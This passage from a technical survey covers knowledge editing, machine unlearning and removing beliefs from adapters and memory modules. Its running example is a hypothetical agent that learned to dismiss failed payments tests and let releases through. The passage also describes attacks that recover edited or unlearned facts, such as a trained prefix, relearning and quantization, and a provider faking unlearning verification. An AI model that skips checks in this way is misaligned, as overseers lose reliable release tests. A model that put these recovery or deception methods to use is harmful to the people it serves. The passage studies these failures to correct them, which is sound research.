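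To get a clear standard, they built a small artificial world in which some facts make others more probable. A person's place of education, for example, affects their likely occupation. They trained a model of 83 million weights on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability that a rational agent should assign after each edit:

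P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

where the sum runs over all schools. The payments belief works the same way. Suppose a failure means a real fault with probability 0.9 if the tests are reliable and 0.1 if they are not. An agent that is 95% sure they are unreliable should put the chance of a real fault at 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. If an edit makes it 95% sure that they are reliable, the figure should rise to 0.86.

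The edited model learned the new fact every time, but when that fact should have changed the answer to a related question, the model answered correctly in 1% of cases. After one edit, it named a woman's new university but not the occupation that now fitted her best. It also became less consistent in judging whether the sentence it had learned was true.

The researchers tried one editing method on a tiny model, so a larger model might do better. The 1% figure worries me more than the missing theory. I don't think the missing theory is the main obstacle for a team correcting one false belief, since the team can list a dozen consequences it cares about and test those.

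### Harder tests since 2025

Early tests overstated how well editing worked, partly because they used teacher forcing, in which researchers feed the model the correct answer piece by piece and check only whether it predicts the next piece. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes results from a 2025 benchmark, QAEdit, which found that without teacher forcing, success can fall when people ask natural questions, when the model writes freely, and when edits accumulate. *CRANE* (2026) describes an edit meant to make an image-reasoning model identify a photograph of a Mexican university library as an Oxford college. The edit looked nearly perfect under teacher forcing, but when the model wrote freely, it named the real building in its reasoning and rejected the false label.

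In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) had models answer freely and used another model to judge the answers. The table gives percentages for a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, tries to confine each change to directions that other facts hardly use. SCR leaves the weights unchanged and looks up the new fact in a text store.

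| Method | Edited fact, one edit | Edited fact, many edits | Consequences, many edits | Unrelated facts, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 46 | 7.6 | 8 |
| SCR | 85 | 90 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

The unedited model scored only 15.5% on the unrelated facts in the last column, so AlphaEdit roughly halved its score. After 100 edits with ROME, the model's accuracy on reasoning tests was close to zero, whereas AlphaEdit left reasoning almost intact.

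Ren and colleagues offer an explanation. A model's hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. What matters is the size of a change relative to the usual signal:

relative change = change in that direction / typical size of the signal in that direction

A change of 0.1 is 1% of a signal of 10, but ten times a signal of 0.01. The researchers hypothesize that a large relative change may give later layers inputs unlike any in their training, and that repeated edits add to the problem. In their data, larger relative changes were associated with worse results for ROME, but the association was much weaker for AlphaEdit.

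A single edit by either method failed more often than it worked, as the first column shows. This matters to a team with only one belief to correct, although that team can ignore the collapse after a hundred edits.

Even after a successful edit, the old answer may be recoverable. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a prefix of 16 artificial tokens to bring back what models had answered before an edit, without changing the models' weights. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, the prefix restored the original model's top prediction for 80.07% of the test facts. A version made of ordinary text, which anyone could type, restored 49.0%.

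The attacker needs the original model, or at least its answers, to train the prefix. The attack hardly matters for the payments belief, since nobody will type such a prefix before a release. If the edited fact is a secret, the attack means that the edit only suppressed it.

### Three unlearning objectives

Unlearning starts from a forget set F of examples the model should lose and a retain set R of examples it should keep. The ideal result is the model that training on R alone would have produced.

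π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to question x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model before unlearning. Ordinary training raises log π(y|x) on its examples. Gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, lowers it on the forget set. The three objectives below build on that idea, and training tries to minimise each of them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) set them out in a common notation in *Negative Preference Optimization*.

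**Gradient difference** lowers the probability of the answers to forget and raises the probability of the answers to keep:

avg over F [log π(y|x)] − avg over R [log π(y|x)]

**A KL penalty** lowers the same probabilities but holds the model close to its earlier self on the retain set:

avg over F [log π(y|x)] + λ × avg over R [KL(π ‖ π₀)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities, p, is from another, q. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible outputs, and is zero when the two agree. λ sets the penalty's weight. Gradient difference trains the model to give the right answers on R, while the KL penalty trains it to keep giving the answers it gave before, right or wrong.

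Both always reward making a forgotten answer less likely, because the logarithm of its probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. With gradient ascent alone, the model soon produced gibberish. The retain terms slow this down but may not prevent it. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that the model still lost much of its general ability with gradient difference.

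**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) replaces the logarithm with a quantity that cannot fall below zero:

(2/β) × avg over F [log(1 + (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^β)]

Let r be the ratio π/π₀, which is 1 at the start. Differentiating the formula shows that NPO's gradient for each answer is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, this multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer has become ten times less likely, and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. NPO therefore makes smaller updates against an answer that the model has mostly stopped giving. If β is close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

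In practice, developers add a retain term to NPO as well. Zhang and colleagues report that their method was the first to give reasonable results when forgetting half of a benchmark's data, whereas earlier methods performed poorly when forgetting a tenth.

None of these objectives specifies what the model should do instead. If the forget set contains the sessions in which the agent ignored payments failures, unlearning makes those replies less likely, but the agent might then stop every release or write nonsense. To correct a false conclusion, the team should add training examples in which the agent investigates the failure.

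### What TOFU and MUSE measure

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning with 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Ohrimenko used the same invented authors to test deletion from a chat history. In *TOFU*, the researchers train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. The researchers can therefore train a second model without the forgotten authors and use it as a control that was never exposed to them.

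Model utility combines scores on the remaining authors, on real authors and on general knowledge. Forget quality starts from the truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. If the wrong answers average 0.02 and the right one has 0.20, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.1, and the model evidently retains the fact. A ratio near 1 means that the model gives the right and wrong answers similar probabilities. The rewording matters because a model may stop reproducing a sentence it was trained on and still retain the fact in it.

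Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares these ratios with those of the control. A high value means that the test found no clear difference. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 out of 1.0 for forgetting 1% of the authors, but that is only two authors and 40 questions, and a test on so few questions can easily miss a difference. Maini and colleagues first tried four methods, and none unlearned effectively.

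The MUSE benchmark, which Shi, Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses real text from news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data, whether the model keeps its other abilities, and whether the unlearning method still works with larger amounts of text and with successive requests. Of eight methods, most reduced recitation and question answering, but only one avoided severe leakage about what had been in the training data.

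The ranking of unlearning methods can depend on which measure is used. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to August 2026, describes a matched comparison on the TOFU benchmark. Gradient difference strongly suppressed the forgotten facts, but the resulting model behaved so differently from the control that the method scored badly on privacy. Leaving privacy out of the total score reversed the method's ranking.

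### Facts that return

A relearning test briefly trains the unlearned model on a little related material and checks whether the forgotten facts come back. The material must not contain the facts under test, or the model would learn them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the forgotten facts into two parts, then trained on one and tested on the other. They chose facts that nobody could infer from one another. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

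*UnlearningSoup* (2026) tested both relearning and prompting attacks on TOFU and found relearning substantially more aggressive. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes work that found unlearning no more robust than ordinary safety training, because both mostly hide knowledge.

Forgotten facts can also return without an attack. Many people quantize a model before running it, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. If quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) measured this effect for unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. At full precision, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83% after quantization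 to 4 bits per weight.

Both results occur because methods that protect a model's other abilities tend to make small changes, which are easy to undo. The quantization paper's remedy is to use larger steps on selected parts of the model, which risks more damage elsewhere.

### How newer methods respond

One reply is to look for weights at which forgetting survives a disturbance. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* explains that standard NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum, a point where the objective is low but rises steeply nearby. Sharpness-aware training minimises the worst case in a small neighbourhood:

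minimise over θ: [max over |δ| ≤ ρ of forget loss(θ + δ)] + λ × retain loss(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is a change an attacker might make to them, and ρ is the largest change considered. A model that still forgets at θ + δ should withstand a short round of retraining that moves the weights no further than ρ.

*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the return of unlearned knowledge after retraining to suppressors, which block the output but leave the knowledge in place. It reports that a method designed to avoid suppressors resists retraining better. Xu and colleagues describe two other approaches. LAU alternates between finding disturbances inside the model that bring the knowledge back and training the model to resist them. PISCES uses a second network to find directions in the feed-forward weights that correspond to a concept, then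 edits those directions. It resisted relearning better than the methods its developers compared it with, but it works only when the second network has isolated the concept, and it does not edit the attention weights.

Progress on the usual benchmarks has been modest. ReGLU, which steers its updates away from directions that the retained data use, has one of the stronger recent results in Xu and colleagues' survey. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and hacking, where guessing would score 25%, it reduced a model's accuracy to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for a rival, and kept at least 95% of the model's general ability. No method leads on every measure, and a method's resistance to the attack it trained against is weak evidence that it will resist other attacks.

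### Checking that a model has unlearned

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular example was in its training data. Models are usually more confident about text they have trained on, so unusually high confidence after unlearning suggests that traces of the example remain. A failed attack is only weak evidence that they are gone, because a better one might succeed. An outsider can also guess that somebody tried to remove a fact if the model's confidence in it is too low. For example, a model that never saw the fact might give the right answer a probability of 5%, while the unlearned model gives it one in a million.

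Relearning tests probe more deeply, but they also need a control model that was never exposed to the facts. If the control learns them just as quickly from the same material, fast relearning is not evidence that the unlearned model retained them. The result also depends on what the tester trains the model on and for how long.

Comparison with a retrained model is the best of the three but usually the least practical, since anyone who can retrain has no need to unlearn. The payments team may be an exception. If it saved a copy of the model before training on the logs, it can remove the sessions that ignored payments failures and repeat only that last stage of training. For the logs, this is full retraining, and it uses none of the objectives described above.

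Even a perfect match with a retrained model would not prove that the data played no part. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, by Thudi and colleagues, rejects the final weights as proof because different data can produce the same ones. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and each training step moves w towards the average of a small batch of numbers. The batches {2, 4} and {3, 3} have the same average, so they move w by the same amount. Someone who trained on the 3s can present a log that lists 2 and 4, and every intermediate weight will match the log.

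In large models the match is approximate, but an auditor has to tolerate small differences anyway because training involves rounding and randomness. A model's owner could therefore claim to have unlearned an example without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of the procedure.

*Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to attack two kinds of check. In one, the owner of the data plants marked examples in it and later tests whether the model still reacts to the mark. In the other, a verifier repeats the provider's recorded training steps. A dishonest provider can pass both by choosing batches from the remaining data that change the weights in nearly the same way as the data it was supposed to drop. The model then keeps much of what it learned from the deleted data, although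 those data don't appear in the training record.

The payments team can treat its own training records as good evidence because it has no reason to deceive itself. A customer who asks a model provider to forget the name of a takeover target lacks that assurance about the provider's records.

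## Removing a belief from adapters and other learned memory modules

The payments team trained an adapter on the agent's logs without changing the base model. An engineer can detach the adapter in seconds, which returns the model to its earlier behavior. But this also removes everything else the adapter learned from those logs. Whether the team can remove only the payments belief depends on how the adapter divides up what it stores.

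### Adapters that learn from an agent's work

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to its output:

output = W x + B A x

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Every lesson changes the same few columns, so no column stores only the payments belief.

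*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes TMEM, which trains such an adapter while the agent works. When the conversation gets too long, the agent turns it into question-and-answer pairs, trains the adapter on them and clears the conversation. On LongMemEval-S, a test of memory for long chats, a model with 4 billion weights scored 41.2 with TMEM and 36.5 with a running text summary. Because the pairs are ordinary text, a team that saves them has a readable list of what the adapter learned, which is useful for deletion. TMEM starts each episode with an empty correction, but within an episode each round of training builds on the last.

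PEAM, an agent for the video game Minecraft, has separate adapters for crafting, gathering and combat. In *PEAM*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the adapters one after another and then retested the early crafting skills. PEAM had lost none of them, whereas a single shared adapter had lost 32.4%. The separation should also help with deletion, because removing the combat adapter leaves the other two unchanged. When no adapter applies, PEAM uses a slower general model, so deleting an adapter may reduce the agent's speed more than its ability. Both papers measure how well agents learn, but neither reports removing a lesson.

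An adapter is easy to detach only while it stays separate from the model's weights, W. Some teams merge the correction into W to make the model faster, and then they need a copy of the original W to undo it. Merging can also change the agent's behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that merging an adapter into a quantized model silently erased small updates, so test results from the separate adapter may not hold for the merged model.

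### Memory layers, latent pools and fast weights

A memory layer replaces one of the model's feed-forward layers with a large table of trainable slots, and each token reads only a few of them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a table of one million slots and taught the model each fact by training only the 500 slots used heavily by that fact but rarely by ordinary text. After the model learned a series of new facts this way, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for training all the weights. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing small model, which avoids training a new one from scratch.

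A team could save the old values of those 500 slots before each fact and write them back to undo it. That would reverse the latest fact exactly, but older facts are harder. If every fact used 500 slots at random, another 999 facts would have changed about 39% of the first one's slots:

1 − (1 − 500/1,000,000)^999 ≈ 0.39

Restoring the old values would then damage some of the later facts. Related facts probably share more slots than this, because the model looks up slots by similarity.

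Latent memory stores information as vectors in the model's hidden layers. MemoryLLM (2024) keeps a fixed-size pool of these vectors. When new text arrives, the model computes new vectors from the text and some of the existing vectors, and drops old ones at random to make room. If a pool holds 1,000 vectors and each update replaces 50, about half of a fact's original vectors are gone after 14 updates. The fact may survive in newer vectors that the model computed from the old ones. Its successor, M+ (2025), moves dropped vectors into a long-term store and can retrieve them, so dropping them does not delete them. According to *TIMA* (2026), agent designs of this type typically rely on modules that stay frozen after deployment. Emptying such a pool would therefore remove everything the agent had stored there.

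Fast weights change while the model reads. In Titans, which Behrouz and colleagues introduced in 2024, a small network inside the model takes a training step on each new piece of text. Surprising text causes larger steps, and the network's older contents gradually decay. *ReTTT* (2026) applies the idea to agents, combining fast weights that last for one episode with written notes on procedures.

Subtracting one update from fast weights doesn't usually undo it, because later updates depend on it. For example, suppose a memory consists of one number, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each value it receives. A first value of 1 moves it to 0.5, and a second value of 3 moves it to 1.75. Subtracting the first change gives 1.25, but a memory that had never received the first value would be at 1.5. The same problem affects any adapter trained in successive steps.

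Subtraction does work if a model's memory is a plain sum of its writes, as in the model tested in *Kathleen Remembers* (2026). With five facts in memory, the model answered 82.5% of questions correctly. After the researchers subtracted one fact's writes, accuracy on that fact fell to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the other four was 84.1%. Reading the memory directly also gave a chance-level result. But the system needs the passage that stated the fact to compute what to subtract. A conclusion such as the payments belief may have no such passage, because the agent inferred it from several.

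### Side memories for edits

GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a model with a list of entries attached to one layer. Each entry has a key, a learned value and a radius. The key is a hidden state saved from the question to be corrected. When a new question's hidden state falls within the radius of a key, that entry's value replaces the layer's normal output. Otherwise the model runs as usual. An engineer can delete an entry and log which entry changed an answer, which is impossible with an ordinary adapter.

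Even so, one belief may have several entries, because a rewording that falls outside an entry's radius needs another entry. If a new correction is close to an old one and has the same answer, GRACE widens the old entry's radius instead of adding an entry, so one entry may also serve several corrections.

WISE (2024) copies part of the model's weights and puts all edits in the copy. A router sends each question to the copy or to the original weights. The copy is easy to discard, but a single edit is hard to extract because WISE trains groups of edits in different parts of the copy and then merges them. *RPMem* (2026) describes ELDER as spreading edits over a mixture of LoRA adapters instead.

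| Memory | Smallest part that can be removed cleanly | Does it match one belief? |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | The adapter | No, it holds every lesson |
| PEAM | The adapter for one type of skill | No, it holds every lesson of that type |
| Memory layer | A slot | No, a fact uses hundreds and may share them |
| MemoryLLM | A vector in the pool | No, a fact can spread to later vectors |
| Titans | The whole state since its last reset | No |
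| A memory that only adds | The writes from one passage | Yes, if one passage states the belief |
| GRACE | An entry | Often, though rewordings may have their own |
| WISE | The copied weights | No, edits share them |

### Few direct tests of deletion

Most experiments on these modules measure accidental forgetting. Researchers rarely remove a chosen fact and then check whether it is gone, and when they do, they use simple facts rather than conclusions that guide an agent's work.

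The closest study to removing a belief from a learned memory module is *Engram Injection*, by Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026). They stored facts about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark in a bank of small, separate units. Each unit has a key computed from the question it answers, and the model gives more weight to units whose keys resemble the current question. The model recalled 1% of the facts chosen for deletion before the researchers added the units, 98% with the units in place, and 1% after they removed those facts' units. Its recall of the other facts stayed at 97%.

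In a separate experiment, where each fact had several dated versions, deletion changed accuracy on the retained versions by up to 4.4 percentage points. One possible reason is that the units' weights must add up to one. If three units have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an engineer removes the first, the other two weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25, although the contents of those units are unchanged. Siavoshian and colleagues caution that removing a unit stops its direct contribution but doesn't prove that related information can't be recovered.

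Correction went much worse than deletion in their tests. They trained a single shared adapter on facts that changed over time and asked 62 pairs of questions, each pair covering the time before and after a change. The adapter answered no pair correctly, while the same base model answered all 62 correctly when it could retrieve dated text records. The test is stricter than the payments team needs, since they need only the current answer, but the result is a reason to keep the account of the outage in text.

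Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, divide one adapter into addresses. The adapter has 32 columns, and each family of facts uses two of them, which gives 496 possible pairs. Each column i fades at its own rate:

Bᵢ after t days = Bᵢ × exp(−t/τᵢ)

With the shortest setting, τ = 25 days, a column keeps 30% of its strength after 30 days and 5% after 75. A second adapter reads the columns and answers "Unknown" when the trace is too weak. Assuming the system always finds the right pair of columns, it recalled 68% of still-valid facts and answered "Unknown" for 59% of expired ones. The best ordinary continual-learning method recalled 82% of valid facts but scored zero on expired facts.

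This gradually suppresses the belief rather than deleting it. Some trace remains after the agent starts answering "Unknown", and a more sensitive reader might recover it. It also has the same weakness as decay in a vector store, which is that the agent would renew the payments belief by using it. Five short training runs on a fact had about the same effect as one run five times as long.

An engineer could delete a fact at once by setting its two columns to zero, but this would also affect any facts stored in the 60 other pairs that share one of those columns. Sharing columns already causes losses in normal use, because a later short-lived fact resets the fading rate of any column it uses. Adding 32 columns reserved for lasting facts raised recall of such facts from 33% to 70% and doubled the adapter's size.

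Selective training does not solve the problem either. *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access* (2026) tests EVAF, which chooses the events that seem most worth training into an adapter. EVAF kept outdated information out of its answers in 95 of 222 cases, compared with 91 for the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper calls the deletion of stale memories unsolved and suggests checking whether a memory is still valid instead of training against it.

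### Two hundred lessons in one adapter

Suppose the payments team trained its adapter on 200 lessons from one week of logs. Six of them, starting with lesson 61, teach the agent to ignore payments failures. Training takes one minute per lesson, and the team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the adapter, after every 50 lessons. These figures are invented.

| Method | Training time | Good lessons lost | What may remain of the belief |
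|---|---|---|---|
| Detach the adapter | None | 194 | Nothing in the adapter |
| Retrain without the six lessons | 194 minutes | None | Any bad lesson the team missed |
| Return to the checkpoint at lesson 50 and stop | None | 144 | Nothing, if the first 50 lessons are clean |
| Return to that checkpoint and replay the rest without the six | 144 minutes | None | Any bad lesson the team missed |
| Unlearn the six inside the adapter | 90 minutes | Unknown | Possibly all of it, suppressed |

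The last row assumes five passes over the six bad lessons and twelve good ones. Unlearning saves less than an hour compared with replay, and the team would then have to run relearning and release tests to find out what the unlearning had achieved. For an adapter this small, retraining or replay is the better choice.

Replay gives the same kind of result as full retraining if the team also saved the optimiser's state, the running averages that determine the size of each training step. Each checkpoint takes little storage. One of PEAM's adapters has about 83 million weights, so at two bytes per weight a checkpoint takes about 166 megabytes, not counting the optimiser's state.

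Finding the six lessons may take longer than the training. Reading all 200 at a minute each takes a person more than three hours, and a word search can miss some, as it can in a text file. Detaching the adapter is the only method that requires no search, so the team can do it as soon as it discovers the problem and retrain afterwards. The team can also include examples of investigated failures in the retraining to correct the belief.

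Detaching an adapter may also undo some of the damage it does to the model's performance on unrelated text. *User as Engram* (2026) trained a separate adapter on each of 20 users' facts. On average, the adapters more than tripled the model's prediction error on unrelated text, whereas storing the facts in a local memory row left it practically unchanged. The base model was small and not instruction-tuned, and instruction-tuned models degraded much less.

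### Splitting the training data in advance

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021, organises training so that deleting an example later means repeating only part of it. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the shard's data in slices and saving a checkpoint after each slice. The system combines the models' predictions, for example by voting. To delete an example, the developer returns to the checkpoint saved before its slice was added and repeats the rest of that shard's training without the example.

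The removal is exact because the deleted example has no influence on the retrained version, as *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) explains. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) works out the cost. With n shards, a deletion repeats half of one shard's training on average:

average cost of one deletion = (1/2) × (1/n) × cost of training on everything

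The price is that every question has to go through all n models, and storing many copies of a full language model is expensive.

Adapters contain about 1% to 5% of a model's weights, according to *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022), so a checkpoint takes up 95% to 99% less space. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes a similar method for recommendation systems, called adapter partition and aggregation, which retrains only the affected adapters and doesn't slow the system down in use. According to the same paper, this method generalises poorly, needs a lot of memory and doesn't scale well to large datasets.

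If the team had trained four adapters on 50 lessons each, removing one bad lesson would take about 25 minutes on average. But six bad lessons scattered at random would affect 3.3 of the four adapters:

4 × (1 − 0.75⁶) ≈ 3.3

Dividing the lessons by test suite works better, because all six then go into the payments adapter. The team can detach that adapter and keep the other three. But a payments adapter can't learn from similar failures in other suites.

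The guarantee carries over to adapters only if the separation is complete. The base model must never have trained on the logs, and every adapter must start from the same untouched state, not from another adapter. Any router or combining step must also be free of the deleted lessons. TMEM doesn't meet the condition on starting states, because each round of training starts from the previous round's weights.

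### When the next adapter learns from the first

Partitioned training also assumes that the model did not produce its own training data, but an agent that learns from its own work trains on data it produced. Suppose the team trained a second adapter on the following week's logs, which the agent produced while using the first adapter, and that in 15 of that week's 200 lessons the agent dismissed a failed payments test because of what it had learned through the first adapter.

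The team then removes the six original lessons and retrains the first adapter. Under SISA's rules, the second adapter needs no change because none of those lessons was in its training data. The agent would still ignore payments failures, and an audit of the training records would not reveal the problem.

Removing the 15 later lessons helps but does not produce the adapter that an agent without the belief would have had. That agent would have investigated some of the failures and logged lessons from them. The team can't recover those lessons by deleting anything, so exact removal would mean redoing the second week's work.

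The designs described above have this dependence built in. In TMEM, the model with the current adapter writes the question-and-answer pairs for the next round of training. PEAM trains on pairs of failed and corrected attempts. It rewards an adapter for preferring the corrected attempt more strongly than the previous version did, so the previous version helps shape the new one. PEAM accepts only attempts that pass a check by the game. A similar check might not catch the payments belief, because a release that skips the payments tests can look like a success.

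Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, describe the same problem in image models that keep learning while people ask for deletions. Their method guides the new model with a frozen copy of the earlier one, after blocking the copy's predictions for the deleted categories. They note that the copy's preferences among the remaining categories still reflect the deleted data, because it was trained on that data. By the time a request arrives, later tasks may also have reused the weights that the deleted data shaped.

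The payments team should therefore store the version of every active adapter with each log. An adapter trained on those logs is a derived record, and its provenance includes the adapters that were active when the logs were written. If an adapter turns out to be faulty, the team can at least list the later adapters trained on logs it influenced, then detach and retrain them.

### What an adapter can recite

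How much text an adapter can reproduce depends on its rank. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, measured this with long texts and with lists of names and phone numbers, and fitted what they call the parametric memory law:

ΔL = C × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b

ΔL is the reduction in loss, or prediction error, on the memorised text, r is the adapter's rank, and ℓ is the text's length in tokens. C, α, β and b are constants fitted for each model and type of text. For example, if α were 0.5 and b were 0, quadrupling the rank would double the reduction. The formula explained at least 98% of the variation in every setting, though the researchers left out cases where the loss was already low.

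An adapter for Qwen3-8B reproduced 2.3% of the phone-list entries exactly at rank 1, 55.5% at rank 8 and all of them at rank 64. A team whose logs may contain secrets therefore has a reason to keep the rank as low as it can. The law describes verbatim recall and doesn't predict how strongly a conclusion will affect what an agent does.

A model can have a low average loss on a text and still fail to reproduce it exactly. If the model always chooses the most probable next token, it will choose the right one whenever that token has a probability above 0.5. Suppose 99 tokens of a text have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.1. The average loss is only 0.033, but the model will probably get that one token wrong, and everything after it may be wrong too.

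Checking that an agent can't recite a secret isn't enough to confirm deletion, because unlearning could lower the probability of a single token and leave the rest intact. Someone who guessed that token could then get the remainder. A probability below 0.5 doesn't show that the token is gone either, because the agent can still recite a token with probability 0.4 if every alternative is less likely.

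Question tests can also overstate what an agent has lost. In *AgentOdyssey* (2026), an agent that trained on its own experience of a text game got worse at answering questions about the game, without a matching loss of progress in it. This is another reason for the payments team to rely on its release test.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) shows how much tests of a model's weights depend on comparison with a model that was never exposed to the deleted information. The paper examines small image models that had unlearned one category of handwritten digits. Four unlearning methods reduced accuracy on that category to zero, but a simple linear conversion of the models' internal features recovered 84% to 97% of it. The same conversion recovered 59% in a model retrained without the category, so only recovery above that level is evidence that information remained after unlearning. Refitting the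 last layer brought even the retrained model to 95%, so that test can barely distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones.

### Does parametric memory have a tombstone?

In a database, a tombstone is a marker that records that an item was deleted. Ding and colleagues write that parametric memory has none, because nobody can delete a fact from a weight matrix the way they would delete a row from a table. They acknowledge that TMEM and PEAM confine a bad update to an adapter, but they find no method for tracing a behaviour to the update that caused it and reversing that update without repeating all the training.

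Their claim holds for an ordinary adapter, whose lessons share the same columns, but not for every kind of learned memory. An engineer can delete a GRACE entry or one of Siavoshian and colleagues' units without retraining anything, and can also trace an answer to an entry in GRACE. Both designs allow deletion because they store learned values as separate items, much as a database does, so they share a database's weakness with near-duplicates.

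Some methods add a module to hide a fact instead of removing the module that contains it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes adapters that suppress unwanted knowledge in the base model. If the base model still contains the knowledge, detaching such an adapter brings it back.

In databases that keep several copies, a tombstone also stops an old copy from restoring the deleted item. Removing an entry or an adapter doesn't offer this protection, so next week's training can restore the payments belief if Monday's logs are still in the training folder. The team has to keep its own list of excluded lessons and apply it before every training run.

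## Agents that hold the same fact in weights and in a store

A list of excluded lessons keeps the old logs out of the next adapter, but it doesn't change the text the agent reads. Suppose the team retrains the adapter without the six bad lessons but overlooks the weekly summary, which still lists payments under "known noise". The agent loads the summary, dismisses the next payments failure and logs what it did. If the team then trains on that week's logs, the belief returns to the weights through new lessons that aren't on the list.

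The belief can also spread from the weights to the store. If the team removes it from every file and vector entry but leaves the old adapter attached, the agent ignores a payments failure, as it learned to do, and then writes in its notes that payments failures are noise.

Wang, Wang and colleagues call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026). Their remedy, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), cleans the memory and then the weights in response to a single request.

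### The memory step

SBU keeps a provenance graph of the agent's memory. When a request arrives, the system works through four operations:

1. It adds the record's identifier to a blocklist that every search consults, so the agent stops receiving the record at once.
2. It follows the graph from the record to the summaries, reflections and knowledge-graph entries derived from it. (A reflection is a note in which the agent comments on its own work.)
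3. It marks the reflections as outdated and lowers the reference count of each shared entry. It removes entries whose count has reached zero.
4. It deletes the record and its vector, and rebuilds the vector index once the blocklist has more than 100 items.

The reference count is meant to protect records that also rest on other sources. In the payments case, it would keep the checklist's exception for 4 December because the bank's message still supports it. But it would also keep the weekly summary, including the payments entry, because the summary has other sources. Someone would then have to rewrite the summary. Wang and colleagues report updating summaries in a demonstration, but their formal definition is stricter than their description because it removes everything derived from the deleted record, so it would delete the exception too.

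The blocklist stores identifiers, not content, so if the model writes the same belief into a new note, the note gets a new identifier and isn't blocked. The weight step is meant to prevent the model from writing the belief again.

### The weight step

Most unlearning objectives make the old answer less likely. SBU instead trains the model to be unsure. With R for the examples to keep, F for those to forget and π for the current model, it minimises

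avg over R [−log π(y|x)] + λ T² × avg over F [KL(π ‖ ρ)]

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the retained examples. In the second, ρ is an untrained network with random weights, so it spreads its probability almost evenly over the possible outputs. T is a temperature, which flattens both sets of probabilities when it is above 1, and λ sets how much forgetting counts.

For example, suppose a question has four possible answers and ρ gives each a probability of 0.25. A model that gives the right answer 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a KL of 1.22. A model that is just as confident in a wrong answer has the same KL, and a model that gives each answer 0.25 has a KL of zero. The confidently wrong model would do best on gradient ascent's objective, because it gives the right answer the lowest probability.

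Making the agent uncertain is a reasonable aim when deleting a secret, but a poor one when deleting the payments belief. An agent that is unsure whether a failed test matters may still let a release through, whereas an agent that had never formed the belief would stop the release.

SBU cleans the memory before training the model, because the text being deleted could otherwise be in the model's context during training and put the fact back into the weights. The main experiments compare doing both steps with doing each one alone, but do not test the reverse order.

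### Medical questions and membership inference

Wang and colleagues tested SBU on three sets of medical questions, using a medical model with 8 billion weights and a memory of 2,000 entries. This table gives results for MedQA, a set of exam questions, after a request to forget 100 of them. The last column gives the chance that a membership inference attack ranks a question from the training data above one that was not in it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

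| Version | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on test questions | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
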